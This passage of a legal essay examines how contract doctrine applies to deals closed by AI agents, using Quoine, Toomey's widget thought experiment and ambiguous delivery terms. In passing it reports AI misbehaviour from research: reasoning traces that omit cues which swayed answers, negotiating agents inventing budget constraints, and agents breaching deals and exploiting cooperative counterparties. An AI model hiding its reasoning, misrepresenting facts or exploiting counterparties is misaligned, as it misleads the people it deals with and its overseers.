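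Resales like these were one reason Mance preferred the more flexible version of the doctrine, under which a court can refuse to undo a contract if undoing it would hurt an innocent third party. Nobody had argued that B2C2's resales were a reason not to undo the trades. Mance also wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he did not accept that people who use them agree to be bound by any result, however bizarre.

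Mance seems right to me about a price 250 times too high, but his test gets harder to apply as the error shrinks.

On the same evening, other traders' programs sold ether to Pulsar at prices from 0.05 to 1 bitcoin. A reasonable trader would probably have thought that 1 bitcoin was a mistake and that 0.05 reflected a thin market, and could have argued either way about most of the prices in between.

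### Which test is closer to manifest meaning?

Mance's test is closer to the objective theory, since it depends on how a reasonable trader would have understood the trades in their circumstances. But it gives that trader more information than the theory normally allows. The theory's reasonable reader knows only what the recipient knew when the message arrived, and nobody at B2C2 knew about these orders at 11:52 pm, so Mance had to imagine a person watching the screen. *Lucy v. Zehmer* also requires the recipient to have believed in the deal, and no human at B2C2 had any belief about these trades until they were over.

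The majority's test is closer to designer's intent, which here is also the deployer's intent because Boonen wrote the program for his own firm. But the majority used his state of mind only to decide whether B2C2 could hold Pulsar and Tomita to the apparent terms of their orders. It did not determine the meaning of B2C2's own offer, which was ether at 10 bitcoin.

*Quoine* is therefore little help to a firm that wants to escape its own agent's promise. If the supplier's software had received the email agreeing to buy brackets at $9, the majority would ask what the supplier's programmer knew about such mistakes. The manager's private instruction to pay $8 would show that the agent made a mistake, but not that the supplier knew of it.

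### When nobody chose the answer

Thorley confined his rule to deterministic programs and expected the law to develop for AI that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* uses the term "Knowledge Issue" for the unresolved problem of whose mental state counts in such cases.

Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, considers *Quoine* a relatively easy case because the software was deterministic, so a court could check what the programmer knew against the program itself. He makes the same point about the contracts imagined in Casey and Niblett's *Self-Driving Contracts* (2017), in which the parties agree on a broad aim and software later works out the specific terms. An early example is car insurance whose price adjusts to how the customer drives. In Hoffman's view, anyone can rerun such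 a program and get the same answer.

Getting the same answer twice may matter less than he suggests. A supplier could turn off the randomness in a language model's word choice, so that the same message nearly always got the same reply, but nobody would have decided what that reply should be. Boonen, by contrast, had picked the number 10 himself and could explain his choice to a court.

The glove supplier's agent could be a language model that a sales manager has told to be helpful and confirm orders for anything in stock. The engineers who trained the model would never have heard of the clinic, and the sales manager would probably have given no thought to mistaken orders. Under the majority's test, the supplier would almost certainly keep its contract for 10,000 boxes, and the less its staff had thought about the agent's instructions, the safer it would be. Low and Mik's objection applies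 here too, and it is stronger than in Boonen's case, because he had at least considered what his program should do in strange conditions.

Under the test, a supplier would still have little defence if it had told its agent to confirm unusually large orders quickly, before customers noticed the mistake. Knowledge counts until the contract forms, so if a supplier learned in May that customers' agents were adding zeros to their orders and had changed nothing by June, a court could also hold that against it.

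Mance's test is easier to apply to language models because it doesn't depend on how the program works. Anyone who saw the clinic order a hundred times its usual quantity would suspect an error. UNCITRAL's optional rule on unexpected actions similarly depends on what the supplier could reasonably be expected to know. Neither would excuse the manufacturer from paying $9 for brackets, because the supplier had quoted $9 and had no reason to be surprised when the buyer agreed.

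Some scholars doubt that a contract exists when the instructions are loose. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes Lauren Scholz's argument that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a promise. On that view, a clinic that told its agent to "keep us stocked with gloves" might not be bound even by an order for 100 boxes. Casey and Niblett "emphatically disagree" with the suggestion that courts should not enforce terms a machine has filled in. They compare such terms to the unread terms in a hundred-page contract, which courts routinely enforce.

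Gilbert + Tobin also describe a proposal by a writer named Oliver, who thinks anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is making an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. A court would then never have to work out what the program believed. Taken literally, this goes too far, because no sensible supplier thinks a veterinary clinic has offered to buy any number of gloves its software might name. The offer would have to be limited to terms a reasonable supplier could take seriously, so courts would still have to decide which orders are obvious mistakes.

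Zhai thinks that existing contract law can deal with autonomous systems' unexpected outputs, their legal status and the validity of their contracts. *Quoine* supports him up to a point. All five appeal judges worked with the existing law of mistake, and the majority thought that courts could adapt it in small steps. But Mance applied the same body of law to the same facts and reached the opposite result. The two opinions therefore show that existing law can deal with a strange contract that a supplier's agent makes at midnight, but they don't settle whether the supplier can keep the contract.

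### What an agent's records can prove

Under either test, lawyers will look for records, and Hoffman distinguishes two kinds. A provenance record shows what instructions an agent received, what it was authorized to do, which tools it used and what it committed to, with times and signatures. A fidelity record would be a trustworthy account of why the agent did what it did. In the brackets dispute, the provenance record would contain the manager's $8 instruction, the supplier's quote and the email agreeing to $9, but only a fidelity record could explain how the agent got from $8 to $9.

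He thinks the companies building payment and commerce systems are well on the way to providing good provenance records, but he is not sure fidelity records exist at all for most of today's models.

A reasoning trace, the text that many models produce on the way to an answer, can look like a fidelity record yet omit something that influenced the answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, planted cues that demonstrably changed a model's answers and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned them. According to Hoffman, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues only about a quarter of the time. If a remark in the supplier's email about other buyers paying $9 had swayed the manufacturer's agent, the agent's trace might easily have left that out.

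That model is several generations old, and the figure should not be applied to current ones. Hoffman also cites research that found models have some real ability to report their own internal states, but that this ability is limited, unreliable and dependent on context. He does not expect it to improve steadily, because training incentives can push a model's reasoning out of the visible text.

Questioning the agent afterwards is worse. A human buyer who explains in court why she agreed to $9 is at least trying to remember, whereas an AI agent writes a new explanation when asked and may write a different one the next day.

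Even if a trace doesn't reveal the agent's reasons, it can still be useful evidence that the system produced a warning before the contract formed. Suppose the glove supplier's log contains the sentence "this is 100 times the customer's usual order and is probably an error", followed by a confirmation of the order. The warning may not have affected what the agent did next, but the supplier could have set up its system to send such warnings to an employee. On the majority's approach, it would matter whether anyone at the supplier had seen the warning, while on Mance's it would only confirm what a reasonable person would have thought anyway.

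### A clause to keep the traces out

Hoffman has drafted a contract clause for parties who want to avoid these disputes. The clause makes the signed order conclusive evidence of what the parties agreed. Prompts, settings, logs and reasoning traces are not terms of the contract, and neither party may demand them or use them to interpret or change its terms. Each party also gives up any claim based on an account of why an agent proposed or accepted something. If a court refuses to exclude the material, the parties still ask it to give the material no weight in interpretation.

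The clause in effect writes a strict version of the objective theory into the contract. It excludes prompts as well as traces, even though Hoffman considers provenance records far more reliable than traces. Excluding prompts makes sense if the aim is to hold each side to what the other could see, since the supplier never saw the $8 instruction, however accurately it was logged. It makes less sense if both firms had privately told their agents that a "unit" was a box of ten, because their prompts would then be the best proof of that shared meaning.

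The exceptions are wide. A party can still use the records to prove fraud, to show that the order is genuine and complete, or to settle a dispute about whether an agent acted within its authority. It can also use them to argue that the contract is invalid on grounds that the law does not let parties waive, such as illegality or unconscionability, and it can disclose them if a court orders it to.

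Parties would probably invoke the exception for authority most often. The manufacturer's most natural complaint is that its agent had no permission to pay $9, and once it says so, the $8 instruction becomes admissible. The manufacturer may still lose, since the supplier can rely on apparent authority. But both sides would have to exchange and argue over the records that the clause was meant to keep out of the dispute.

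The outcome of a case like *Quoine* is less clear. The exceptions do not mention mistake, and parties can generally decide by contract who bears the risk of one. The clinic could argue that it wanted the supplier's log to prove what the supplier knew, not to interpret the order. The supplier would answer that the clinic had given up claims based on an agent's account of its reasons. If the log contained the sentence about a probable error, the whole case might depend on whether that sentence explains why the agent accepted the order or only records what it had noticed.

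## Two language models agree on a price for widgets

In *Quoine*, Boonen had picked the price of 10 bitcoin himself, and the manager who wanted brackets at least had $8 in mind. In *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, Toomey (2026) imagines two large language models exchanging messages without any such person involved. One writes that it can do 1,000 widgets for $1,000, and the other answers "You got a deal!" Nobody has put either model to work or is waiting for the widgets or the money.

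A stranger who read the messages would probably say the two parties had agreed on a sale. If agreement depends only on how the words look to an outsider, there is a contract, and a court should enforce it "by the state's monopoly on violence if necessary". Toomey, who teaches contracts at Iowa, considers that conclusion "rather profoundly out to lunch". Both quotations appear in a summary by Hoffman, who accepts most of Toomey's theory but doubts that it helps with real disputes.

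The zombies in the title come from philosophy, where a zombie is an imagined being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner experience. Toomey thinks a language model might be like that, able to pass for a person in conversation without meaning or wanting anything.

### The argument step by step

Toomey's argument is a reductio, which means that he adopts a view for the sake of argument and derives something absurd from it.

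1. Under the objective theory, taken literally, there is a contract whenever a reasonable person would see agreement in the words. The widget messages pass this test.
2. Neither model meant anything by its words.
3. None of the reasons for enforcing contracts applies to the widget deal.
4. The literal theory therefore requires courts to enforce a deal that they have no reason to enforce, so the theory must be false.

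Toomey draws on two accounts of meaning to support the claim that nobody meant anything. On one, an utterance means whatever the speaker is trying to communicate. A trader who says "a thousand for a thousand" is offering widgets at a dollar each because that is what she wants the buyer to understand. A model that isn't trying to communicate anything therefore means nothing.

On the other account, which Hoffman calls the more popular, sentences have a literal meaning that does not depend on any speaker. Anyone who knows English could understand "I can do 1,000 widgets for $1,000" on a scrap of paper found in the street. But even then, the words are a communicative act, such as an offer, only if they have an intentional source. Toomey's example is a cloud formation that happens to spell "If you build it, he will come", a line from the film *Field of Dreams*. A farmer could read the words, but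 nobody would have told him anything, so if he built a baseball field he could not complain that someone had broken a promise.

Unlike a cloud, a language model learned its phrases from text that people wrote to each other. That difference may not matter much, because a parrot learns its phrases from people too. But if clouds spelled out "brackets $9" and a supplier pointed at them and told a buyer "that's my price", she would have made an offer, because she used the words to do business. The widget exchange has nobody using the words in that way.

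The argument depends more on the claim that there is no reason to enforce the deal. Hoffman lists the justifications that Toomey considers: autonomy, reliance, relational solicitude and market insight. Roughly, contract law lets people commit themselves by choice, protects those who act on a promise, supports the relationships in which people deal with each other, and lets markets draw on what people know and want. All of these refer to the mental states of persons. The model that "bought" the widgets has not turned down another seller and will not miss them if they never arrive. Toomey says only that it is "not clear" that the model's words mean anything, but even if they had a perfectly good literal meaning, a court would still need a reason to act on them.

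The legal step is the weakest. It fits Holmes's formula about external signs, but the test in *Lucy v. Zehmer* also requires the recipient to have believed the deal was real, and on Toomey's assumptions neither model believed anything. The reductio therefore refutes the theory as students memorise it, but not the version that courts mostly apply.

The requirement of belief gives the right answer for the widgets, but it would still be a problem for courts. When two real firms' agents close an order overnight, nobody at either firm has any belief about that order, as in *Quoine*. A court that wanted to enforce the order would have to find the belief elsewhere, perhaps in each firm's general expectation that orders placed through these systems are binding.

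### Solan's rule of evidence

Toomey replaces the literal theory with one from Solan, who thinks the main purpose of contract law is to enforce agreements that people really made. On this view, judges look at appearances because appearances are usually good evidence of what the parties agreed to. Most people use words in the ordinary way, so a judge who reads them that way will usually understand what the speaker meant.

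Solan applies this to a famous remark by the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1911 that a party would be held to the usual meaning of his words even if "twenty bishops" proved that he had intended something else. Hand added that if the parties' other words or acts show that they gave a term a special meaning, that meaning prevails. Solan concludes that Hand was excluding only testimony about intentions nobody had expressed at the time, although lawyers quote the remark as proof that intention is irrelevant.

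The widget deal belongs in the row of Solan's table where a reasonable person would see a promise but the speaker intended none and the recipient saw none. He puts jokes that both sides understand, and a law professor who "offers" her car to a student to illustrate a rule, in the last row, where a reasonable person would not see a promise either. Neither row produces a contract. Solan quotes an Oregon judge who thought that even "the staunchest objectivist" would not let a jury enforce an apparent agreement if neither party thought the other meant it. The first Restatement's drafters suggested that courts could impose such a contract, but Solan thinks that practice follows the treatise writer Arthur Corbin, who said that doing so would "hold justice up to ridicule". On Toomey's view, the two models were incapable of meaning the sale, unlike the professor and her student.

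If appearances mattered only as evidence, however, better evidence should override them. Hoffman reports Toomey's view that Zehmer lost because courts don't trust a self-serving story told after the event. But the manager's $8 instruction was logged before the dispute, so on a purely evidentiary view it should free the manufacturer from the $9 price.

Solan avoids that result with a further explanation he calls formation estoppel. An estoppel prevents someone from asserting a fact, even a true one, because of what they led another person to believe. Under formation estoppel, a speaker cannot deny that she meant to commit herself if a reasonable person would take her words as a promise and the recipient took them that way as part of a bargain. The rule applies even if the supplier has not yet cut any steel. This distinguishes it from promissory estoppel, an established doctrine that protects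 people who have acted, or held back from acting, because of a promise.

Solan sees this as a choice between a speaker who at best misspoke and at worst acted dishonestly, and a recipient who did nothing wrong. For AI agents, the estoppel matters more than the rule of evidence, because their deployers will often have strong proof of what they privately wanted. The estoppel also makes Solan's theory less favourable to deployers than the word "subjective" suggests, because the supplier's state of mind can bind the manufacturer to a price it can prove it did not intend.

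### Intent without a mind

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that intent is a tool the law uses to decide when a statement has legal effect, who deserves blame and who should bear a risk, rather than a mental state that courts try to find. Courts infer intent from conduct and sometimes assign it to a person or body that had none.

Corporations are their best example. A company has no mind, but American courts have convicted companies of crimes by attributing an employee's state of mind to the firm or by adding together what several employees knew. The doctrine of wilful blindness works similarly.

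Gervais and Nay use such cases to answer the philosopher John Searle, who argued that computers have at most "derived" intentionality, meaning that anything their states appear to mean comes from the people who designed them. Gervais and Nay reply that the law has never required intent to be original, since a company's intent derives from its staff and an employee's authority from her employer.

They also separate two questions that the widget example runs together. Status is whether something is a legal person, and attribution is whose intent and responsibility its conduct represents. In a line quoted by the law firm Jones Walker, they write that "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." They are content to leave legal personhood to humans and organisations.

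This provides a better reply to Toomey's reductio than they spell out. In their account, contract law requires assent from a party who can bear responsibility, and the widget exchange has no such party. Even a strict objectivist can therefore refuse to enforce the deal, because a theory of how to read the parties' words doesn't determine who counts as a party. Some scholars would let sufficiently capable machines become parties. According to the legal review site Jotwell, Linarelli would first require human-like cognitive capabilities. A zombie might pass that test, since it can do everything a person does, but it would still fail Toomey's.

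Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave in the ways that lead courts to infer purpose in people. In one, an agent had to build a working web server while the researchers introduced missing files, permission errors and other faults. In 50 trials it never switched goals, and it nearly always tried another approach instead of repeating a failed command.

In the other, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One was told to keep the cost down and obtain the source code, and the other was told to maximise revenue and protect the intellectual property. Neither had a template. They agreed every time, usually in fewer than half the permitted rounds, and wrote terms that appeared in neither side's instructions. They also invented budget limits and cost constraints.

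Gervais and Nay see structured strategy in these results, but the perfect record of agreement could also mean that the models agreed too readily. If a human buyer reached a deal in 100 negotiations out of 100, her employer would wonder whether she was conceding too much. In either case, the experiment shows how far an agent's statements can depart from anything a person had in mind. If the buyer's agent writes that its budget is $40,000 when it has no such budget, the seller will still take this as the buyer's statement. Gervais and Nay note that principals are generally liable for misrepresentations their agents make within the scope of their authority.

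Toomey could exploit a weakness in the comparison with corporations. When a court adds up the knowledge of three employees, it combines things that people did know, but nobody at either firm would have known anything about a licence term that two agents made up. Gervais and Nay also go too far when they write that contract law "has never treated intent as an inner mental state", since Solan's table has two rows in which the parties' actual understanding overrides appearances. History gives them some support, though. Solan repeats the law professor Todd Rakoff's point that the objective approach became popular partly because corporations were making more of the contracts, and it was hard to say which individual's intention was the company's.

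### Hoffman's three replies

Hoffman argues that judges and arbitrators will see agents that firms and consumers use, not the widget case. He has three objections to applying Toomey's argument to those agents.

He begins with the statutes on electronic agents, which derive the missing intention from how the machine was programmed and used. This goes against the premise that nobody meant anything. Toomey answers that such attribution is a fiction and needs its own justification. Hoffman thinks it has one that Solan would accept, since it settles which human is responsible for an automated deal. He adds that arguing against enforcing such contracts sounds like claiming that 49 state legislatures got it wrong.

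Toomey can fairly say that the American rule covers the "electronic agents of the parties", and that his widget models don't act for any parties. A legislature can also adopt a useful fiction without settling what words mean. But when an agent does have a deployer, a judge in one of those states has to apply the statute, even if she disagrees with its philosophy.

Hoffman next objects that the premises about meaning and about reasons are plausible for the widgets because no people are involved, but become doubtful when there are real principals. Toomey's answer is what Hoffman calls incorporation by reference. Two people can agree to accept whatever a model produces, just as they could agree to let a coin toss decide the price, and a court then enforces the agreement between the people.

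This describes Quoine's exchange fairly well, since its users had accepted terms that made filled orders irreversible. It doesn't describe the brackets deal, because the manufacturer and the supplier never agreed in advance to accept whatever the agent wrote, and the agent's email is the only evidence that they agreed on anything. Hoffman describes this as a third category, in which principals authorised the agent but not the transaction. In one of his examples, a shopper's agent accepts a warranty disclaimer that doesn't meet federal disclosure rules. The shopper meant to buy something but hadn't thought about the warranty.

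Toomey might borrow a point from one of Solan's footnotes. Courts sometimes enforce terms that neither side considered, but in such cases the parties at least intended to be bound by the contract as a whole. A shopper who sends an agent to buy a toaster presumably intends to buy it on some set of terms, so this point would bring many ordinary purchases within Toomey's theory. It works less well for the brackets, because the manager considered the price and chose a different one.

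The last objection is to the premise that there is no reason to enforce the deal. A supplier who has shipped real widgets has relied on it, and holding a trial about the "real agreement" behind every automated order would be expensive. Hoffman also fears that if deployers could disown their agents, they might disclaim assent itself, much as AI providers already use their terms of service to disclaim warranties and the accuracy of the output.

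The supplier's reliance is consistent with Toomey's theory, because the supplier's staff are people with beliefs and plans, and Toomey claims only that every justification for contract ultimately depends on people. But then the state of mind that justifies enforcement is the recipient's. Someone who enforces the $9 price for the supplier's sake can still call himself a subjectivist, but he is no longer judging the contract by what the manager wanted. Toomey would have more trouble with the worry that deployers could disown their agents. He could answer, as Solan does, that evidentiary rules exist to stop people from escaping their commitments, but that answer covers only deployers who meant to commit themselves.

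Hoffman thinks Toomey's framework would have made Air Canada's "separate legal entity" defence available. This criticism seems unfair to Toomey, because something without a mind can hardly be responsible for its own actions. Toomey's theory might instead offer the defence that the chatbot's sentence about refunds was no more a statement than letters in a cloud are. Moffatt could have replied that the airline had put the chatbot on its website for customers to read what it wrote.

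### Documents, agreements and what models can do

Eliza Mik, who had criticised the trial judgment in *Quoine*, points out in *Contractual Deepfakes* (2026) that a contract is an agreement, and that a document can look exactly like a contract without recording an agreement. Examples include a blank template and a complete draft left over from failed negotiations. Neither binds anyone until the parties adopt it. This will remain true however good AI systems become, and it explains, without any theory of language, what is wrong with the widget deal. Mik also accepts that where a text came from doesn't matter under the objective theory. If two firms sign a contract that a model generated, a court will generally assume that it represents their agreement, even if neither of them read it.

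Her description of the technology, however, is out of date. She writes that language models have no sense of context, cannot reason, and are a sophisticated form of autocomplete. But the agents in Gervais and Nay's negotiations responded to each other's moves and drafted provisions to suit. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated a catering contract and then had to perform it while chance events changed the conditions. They got good results for themselves, but by breaching agreements and taking advantage of cooperative counterparties in 16% to 90% of episodes. An agent that gains this much from well-chosen breaches is doing more than repeating popular clauses. The result also gives a counterparty a practical reason to want a person to be responsible when an agent says "deal".

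Evidence of this kind does not weaken Toomey's argument, because a zombie by definition behaves just as a person would, so no test of performance could show that it meant what it wrote. A critic could instead argue that intention is only an internal state that directs behaviour towards a goal. Gervais and Nay call this functional intentionality, and in that sense the second model may well have intended to close the widget deal. Toomey would then have to defend his view that meaning requires more. But his point about reasons would hold, since there would still be no person who wanted the widgets.

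### Whose mind could stand behind the words?

If Toomey is right that an acceptance needs a mind behind it, the mind behind the email "agreed, 1,000 units at $9" could be that of the company that developed the model, the manager who used the agent or the manufacturer that deployed it.

Under Searle's idea of derived intentionality, a machine's apparent meaning comes from its designers, so the meaning here would be the developer's. But the developer had never heard of the brackets. Gervais and Nay quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and note that even the designers cannot see how a model reaches its decisions. A developer can say what it wanted the model to be like in general, but not what it meant by a sentence it never planned.

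Another difficulty is that the buyer's agent and the seller's agent could easily run on the same model. The developer's intention would then be the same on both sides of the bargain, even though the buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one. The developer's intention can help show that an agent malfunctioned, but it cannot show what either party agreed to.

The manager is much more like an ordinary speaker, because she was thinking about this purchase. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) raises the possibility that intent "migrates upstream", so that courts would find the parties' will in their instructions to their agents. Courts would then use prompts as they now use earlier drafts and conversations, and the parties could limit that use with a clause making the final text the whole agreement. The paper does not claim to have solved the problem that the usual tools of interpretation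 do not help with a principal who "never read, drafted, or contemplated the clause". For example, if the agent also accepted a penalty for late payment, an instruction about price would not show what the manager meant by the penalty.

Interpreting the email by the manager's intention gives the wrong result even on the price. The supplier has only the email, and could not take "agreed at $9" to mean $8. If meaning is whatever the speaker is trying to communicate, the email is meaningless, since the manager never tried to tell the supplier anything about $9. The manufacturer could then choose whether to keep or escape the deal, a choice that Solan's estoppel prevents.

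The manufacturer's intention in deploying the agent is vaguer than the manager's, which makes it more useful. The firm connected the agent to its mailbox so that suppliers would treat the agent's messages as coming from the firm. On the literal account of meaning, that seems to give the email enough of an intentional source to count as a communication. Its content can then come from ordinary English and what the supplier knew about the negotiations. The firm does not need to have thought about $9, just as the supplier who pointed at the clouds did not need to have arranged the letters.

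The deployer's intention causes problems if courts also let it determine what a message means. BMW Toronto intended Quinn only to pass on offers that people had made. If that intention determined what Quinn's texts meant, no price Quinn made up could have been an offer, however reasonably Giacomelli understood it as one. A firm could write in its agent's settings that it means nothing the agent says, and then take orders without being committed to any of them. The general intention may also not cover a message, as with the veterinary clinic's X-ray machine, and the seller then has to rely on apparent authority or a statute.

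None of these difficulties would arise if a widget maker had used the first of Toomey's models and a hardware chain had used the second, each in its ordinary business. The same two messages would then be a sale at a dollar a widget, even if nobody at either company had ever thought of the number 1,000.

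## An ambiguous term in a deal closed by two agents

The two messages about widgets were clear about the price, but delivery dates cause more trouble. Suppose a café company is opening a new branch on Saturday, 14 March 2026, and tells its AI agent to buy 40 chairs. By 2 a.m. on Tuesday, 3 March, the agent has found a furniture maker that the company has never dealt with and has agreed with the maker's own AI agent on 40 chairs at $90 each, "delivery within 10 days". The chairs arrive on Tuesday, 17 March.

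If the ten days include weekends, they ended on Friday the 13th and the maker was late. If they are business days, they ended on the 17th and the maker was on time. The café spent $1,200 renting chairs for its opening and wants the maker to pay.

Both firms accept that they have a contract and disagree only about what it requires. Hoffman points out that the objective theory is not enough to decide the case when the words really do support both readings. Courts then look for what these parties understood, and if they cannot determine that, they use tie-breaking rules.

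### Whose meaning prevails

Section 201 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook reproduces, starts from what each party took the term to mean when they made the agreement. If both gave it the same meaning, the court uses that meaning. So if the café and the maker had both set up their agents to count delivery times in business days, the chairs were on time, even if a stranger reading the order would have counted the weekends. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a contractor is paid by the area of "concrete surface" in a bridge deck. A deck also has sides and an underside, but both parties had used estimates of the top surface alone, so the term covers only the top.

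It is less obvious how a firm can give a meaning to a phrase that nobody there has read. The best evidence of the firm's meaning is its instructions and settings, which are easier to trust than a reasoning trace. The café never told its agent how to count days, but if it asked for chairs "before we open on the 14th", a court could infer that the café meant a period ending by then.

If the parties meant different things, the more innocent party's meaning prevails under section 201. The maker's meaning prevails if the café knew, or had reason to know, that the maker counted business days, and the maker had no reason to know that the café counted differently. That could happen if the maker's agent had sent a link to a shipping page stating that only Monday to Friday count, and the café's agent had opened it. The café's meaning prevails if its agent had written "we open on Saturday the 14th and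 need the chairs by then" and the maker had sent no such link. If both agents had sent their messages, both firms had reason to know of the difference, and neither meaning prevails under the section.

The phrase "reason to know" is useful for automated deals because it lets a court ask what a firm should have understood from the messages its agent received, without deciding whether software knows anything.

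In *Joyner v. Adams* (1987), a North Carolina appeal court said that when the parties meant different things, a court should almost always ask whether either knew, or should have known, what the other meant. A developer had leased land for an office park and owed extra rent unless he developed all of it by a deadline. The landowner thought this required the developer to have at least started every building. The developer thought it was enough to subdivide the land and make it ready for building, which he had done on the one lot that still had no building. The trial judge found that the two had meant different things but still awarded the landowner $93,695.75 by reading the clause against the developer. The appeal court sent the case back because the judge had made no finding about what either side knew or should have known.

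### Two ships called Peerless

Sometimes neither party had reason to know what the other meant. The classic example is the 1864 English case *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, available as a short report on Justia. The buyers agreed to take 125 bales of cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay". Two ships called Peerless sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship and refused the cotton from the December one, so the seller sued.

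The seller's lawyer argued that the ship's name mattered only if the ship sank, and that a party's intention doesn't count unless the party states it at the time. Chief Baron Pollock compared the contract to a sale of wine from a named estate when two estates have that name. The buyers' lawyer then argued that there was "no consensus ad idem", meaning no agreement on the same thing, and therefore no contract. The judges stopped him there and decided for the buyers without giving reasons. Lawyers remember the phrase from his argument as the rule in the case. The seller had argued only that the buyers' story was no defence in law, so the judges took the story as true, and the buyers never had to prove which ship they had in mind.

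Hoffman teaches *Raffles* as a freak case, but he thinks disputes like it could become ordinary when two agents close a deal overnight with no shared usage and nothing "built up around the words to break the tie". He also allows that such disputes may stay rare, or that firms may write terms precisely enough to leave nothing to argue about.

Even so, a court would probably not undo the sale of the chairs. In *Raffles* the ship's name identified which cotton the buyers had bought, whereas the café bought the same 40 chairs on either reading. Section 204 of the Restatement lets a court supply a reasonable term where the parties made a sufficiently definite bargain but did not agree on an essential term. For instance, when a contract for a single delivery gives no date, the law requires delivery within a reasonable time. A judge who found that the firms never agreed on what "10 days" meant could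 ask whether two weeks was a reasonable time for 40 chairs, which it probably was unless the maker knew about the opening.

The burden of proof may settle the matter sooner, because an ambiguity that nobody can resolve tends to hurt whichever firm has to sue. The café is suing for its rental costs, so it has to show that the ten days included weekends. If it can't, it loses the claim and keeps the chairs. But if the café had turned the chairs away on the 17th and the maker had sued for the price, the maker would have had to show that it delivered on time. In *Raffles*, the seller sued and lost. In *Joyner*, the landowner sued, and the appeal court told the trial judge to reject her claim unless the developer had reason to know her meaning and she had no reason to know his.

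### What the canons have to work with

Before judges give up on an ambiguous term, they apply guidelines called canons of interpretation, as Judge Friendly did in *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp.* (1960). A Swiss company had ordered frozen chicken from New York in two sizes, and the larger birds were old and fit only for stewing. The company argued that "chicken" meant a young bird. Friendly considered the word by itself, then the contract, the negotiations and how the poultry trade used the word, and finally the market price and what the parties did afterwards.

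Ordinary meaning comes first, and it applies even if the two agents have never dealt with each other. In everyday English, "days" includes Saturdays, and the Restatement prefers the generally prevailing meaning unless something indicates a different one. That favours the café, and some judges would decide the case on that alone. The maker would answer that people who sell furniture usually think in working days, because workshops and carriers often close at weekends.

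The rest of the document may help. If the order gives the café "5 business days" to report damage, the drafters knew how to exclude weekends, so the delivery period presumably includes them. If payment is due in "30 calendar days", the delivery period presumably excludes weekends. These inferences assume that somebody chose the words with care. Under the Restatement's comments, they are strong for an agreement that experts drafted for one transaction and weaker for a standard form. A contract that two language models wrote can look custom-drafted but should be read as cautiously as a standard form, because the models may have taken the damage and delivery clauses from different kinds of contract.

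The messages between the agents are often more informative. Suppose the maker's agent first offered delivery in two weeks, the café's agent asked for something faster, and the maker's agent replied "10 days". On the maker's reading, its agent conceded nothing, because ten business days are two weeks. The café's reading therefore makes much better sense of the exchange. The Restatement uses similar reasoning for a patent licence with a royalty of 50 cents per thousand feet of pipe up to five million feet a year, and 30 cents above that. If the lower rate applied to the whole output of a busy year, the licensee would pay less for six million feet than for four million, so it must apply only to the excess.

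Agents can exchange forty messages in a few minutes, and each message gives both sides shared context. Hoffman may therefore be too pessimistic in comparing an overnight deal between strangers' agents to Mad Libs, the party game in which players fill in blanks in a story they have not seen.

The café and the maker do lack past conduct that could help interpret the term. Courts give great weight to how the parties have carried out the contract (its course of performance), and also consider how they behaved under earlier contracts (their course of dealing). In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a company keeps paying royalties on a secret formula for 25 years after medical journals have published it, then claims that its duty to pay ended when the formula stopped being secret. Its payments are strong evidence against that claim. The café and the maker have no earlier contracts, and under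 the Restatement a single delivery does not count as a course of performance.

Agents could build up a history quickly. If these two had closed sixty orders since January, and every one had arrived within ten business days without a complaint, the café would have a hard time insisting in March that weekends count. It might still argue that none of its staff had ever compared the delivery dates with the orders, because the rule on course of performance requires that the other side knew how the work was going and had a chance to object.

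The last possible guide is trade usage, such as a custom among furniture makers of counting in business days. In the Restatement's example, a contract calls for horsemeat scraps with "minimum 50% protein", and both parties know that the trade treats 49.5% as 50%. But the café is not in the furniture trade, just as the seller in *Frigaliment* was new to the poultry trade. Judge Friendly held that the buyer therefore had to prove either that the seller actually knew of the usage or that it was so widely known that the court could infer he knew. Friendly also gave little weight to a witness who testified that "chicken" meant a broiler, because the witness took care to write "broiler" in his own orders. Furniture makers who testified to a custom of counting business days would face the same problem if their own quotes spelled out "business days".

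The price can also be a clue. The Swiss company had offered 33 cents a pound for the larger birds when young ones of that size cost 35 to 37 cents, and it could hardly have expected the seller to deliver at a loss. If the café had paid $300 extra for express delivery, it would be hard to believe it had agreed to wait two weeks.

Friendly still could not tell which meaning the parties had used, and the buyer lost because it had the burden of proof. *Generative Gap Filling* proposes that judges also use language models' predictions of what the rest of a contract implies as evidence.

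### Reading the term against its supplier

Another tie-breaker is *contra proferentem*, Latin for "against the one who puts it forward". Under Section 206 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, courts choosing between reasonable meanings should usually pick the one that is worse for the party who supplied the wording, or "from whom a writing otherwise proceeds". By this rule, the 10 days included weekends if the maker supplied "within 10 days", but excluded them if the café did, which gave the maker until the 17th.

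*Joyner* gives several reasons for the rule. The party that chose the words probably protected its own interests and is more likely to have noticed that they were unclear. It may even have left them unclear on purpose. Horton (2009) describes a dispute that shows what could happen without such a rule. Ford's sales memoranda had promoted option packages with an "upgraded radiator". When the plaintiffs relied on the phrase, Ford argued that the wording was so ambiguous that it might mean a different piece of equipment or "something else entirely".

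The rule has Roman roots, and most legal systems have some version of it. *Internationality Overreach in the Interpretation of Uniform Private Law Conventions* (Kryla-Cudna, 2025) shows that these versions differ a good deal. A 1993 directive on unfair terms requires every EU member state to apply the rule to consumer contracts, but only some extend it to contracts between businesses. Judges in some countries use it only as a last resort, while judges in others use it as soon as a term has two possible meanings.

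Under section 69 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, if a term in a consumer contract could have different meanings, the one most favourable to the consumer prevails. On that wording, it does not matter who supplied the term, so a person buying chairs for her kitchen might benefit even if her own AI agent had suggested "within 10 days". The café cannot use the section because it is a business.

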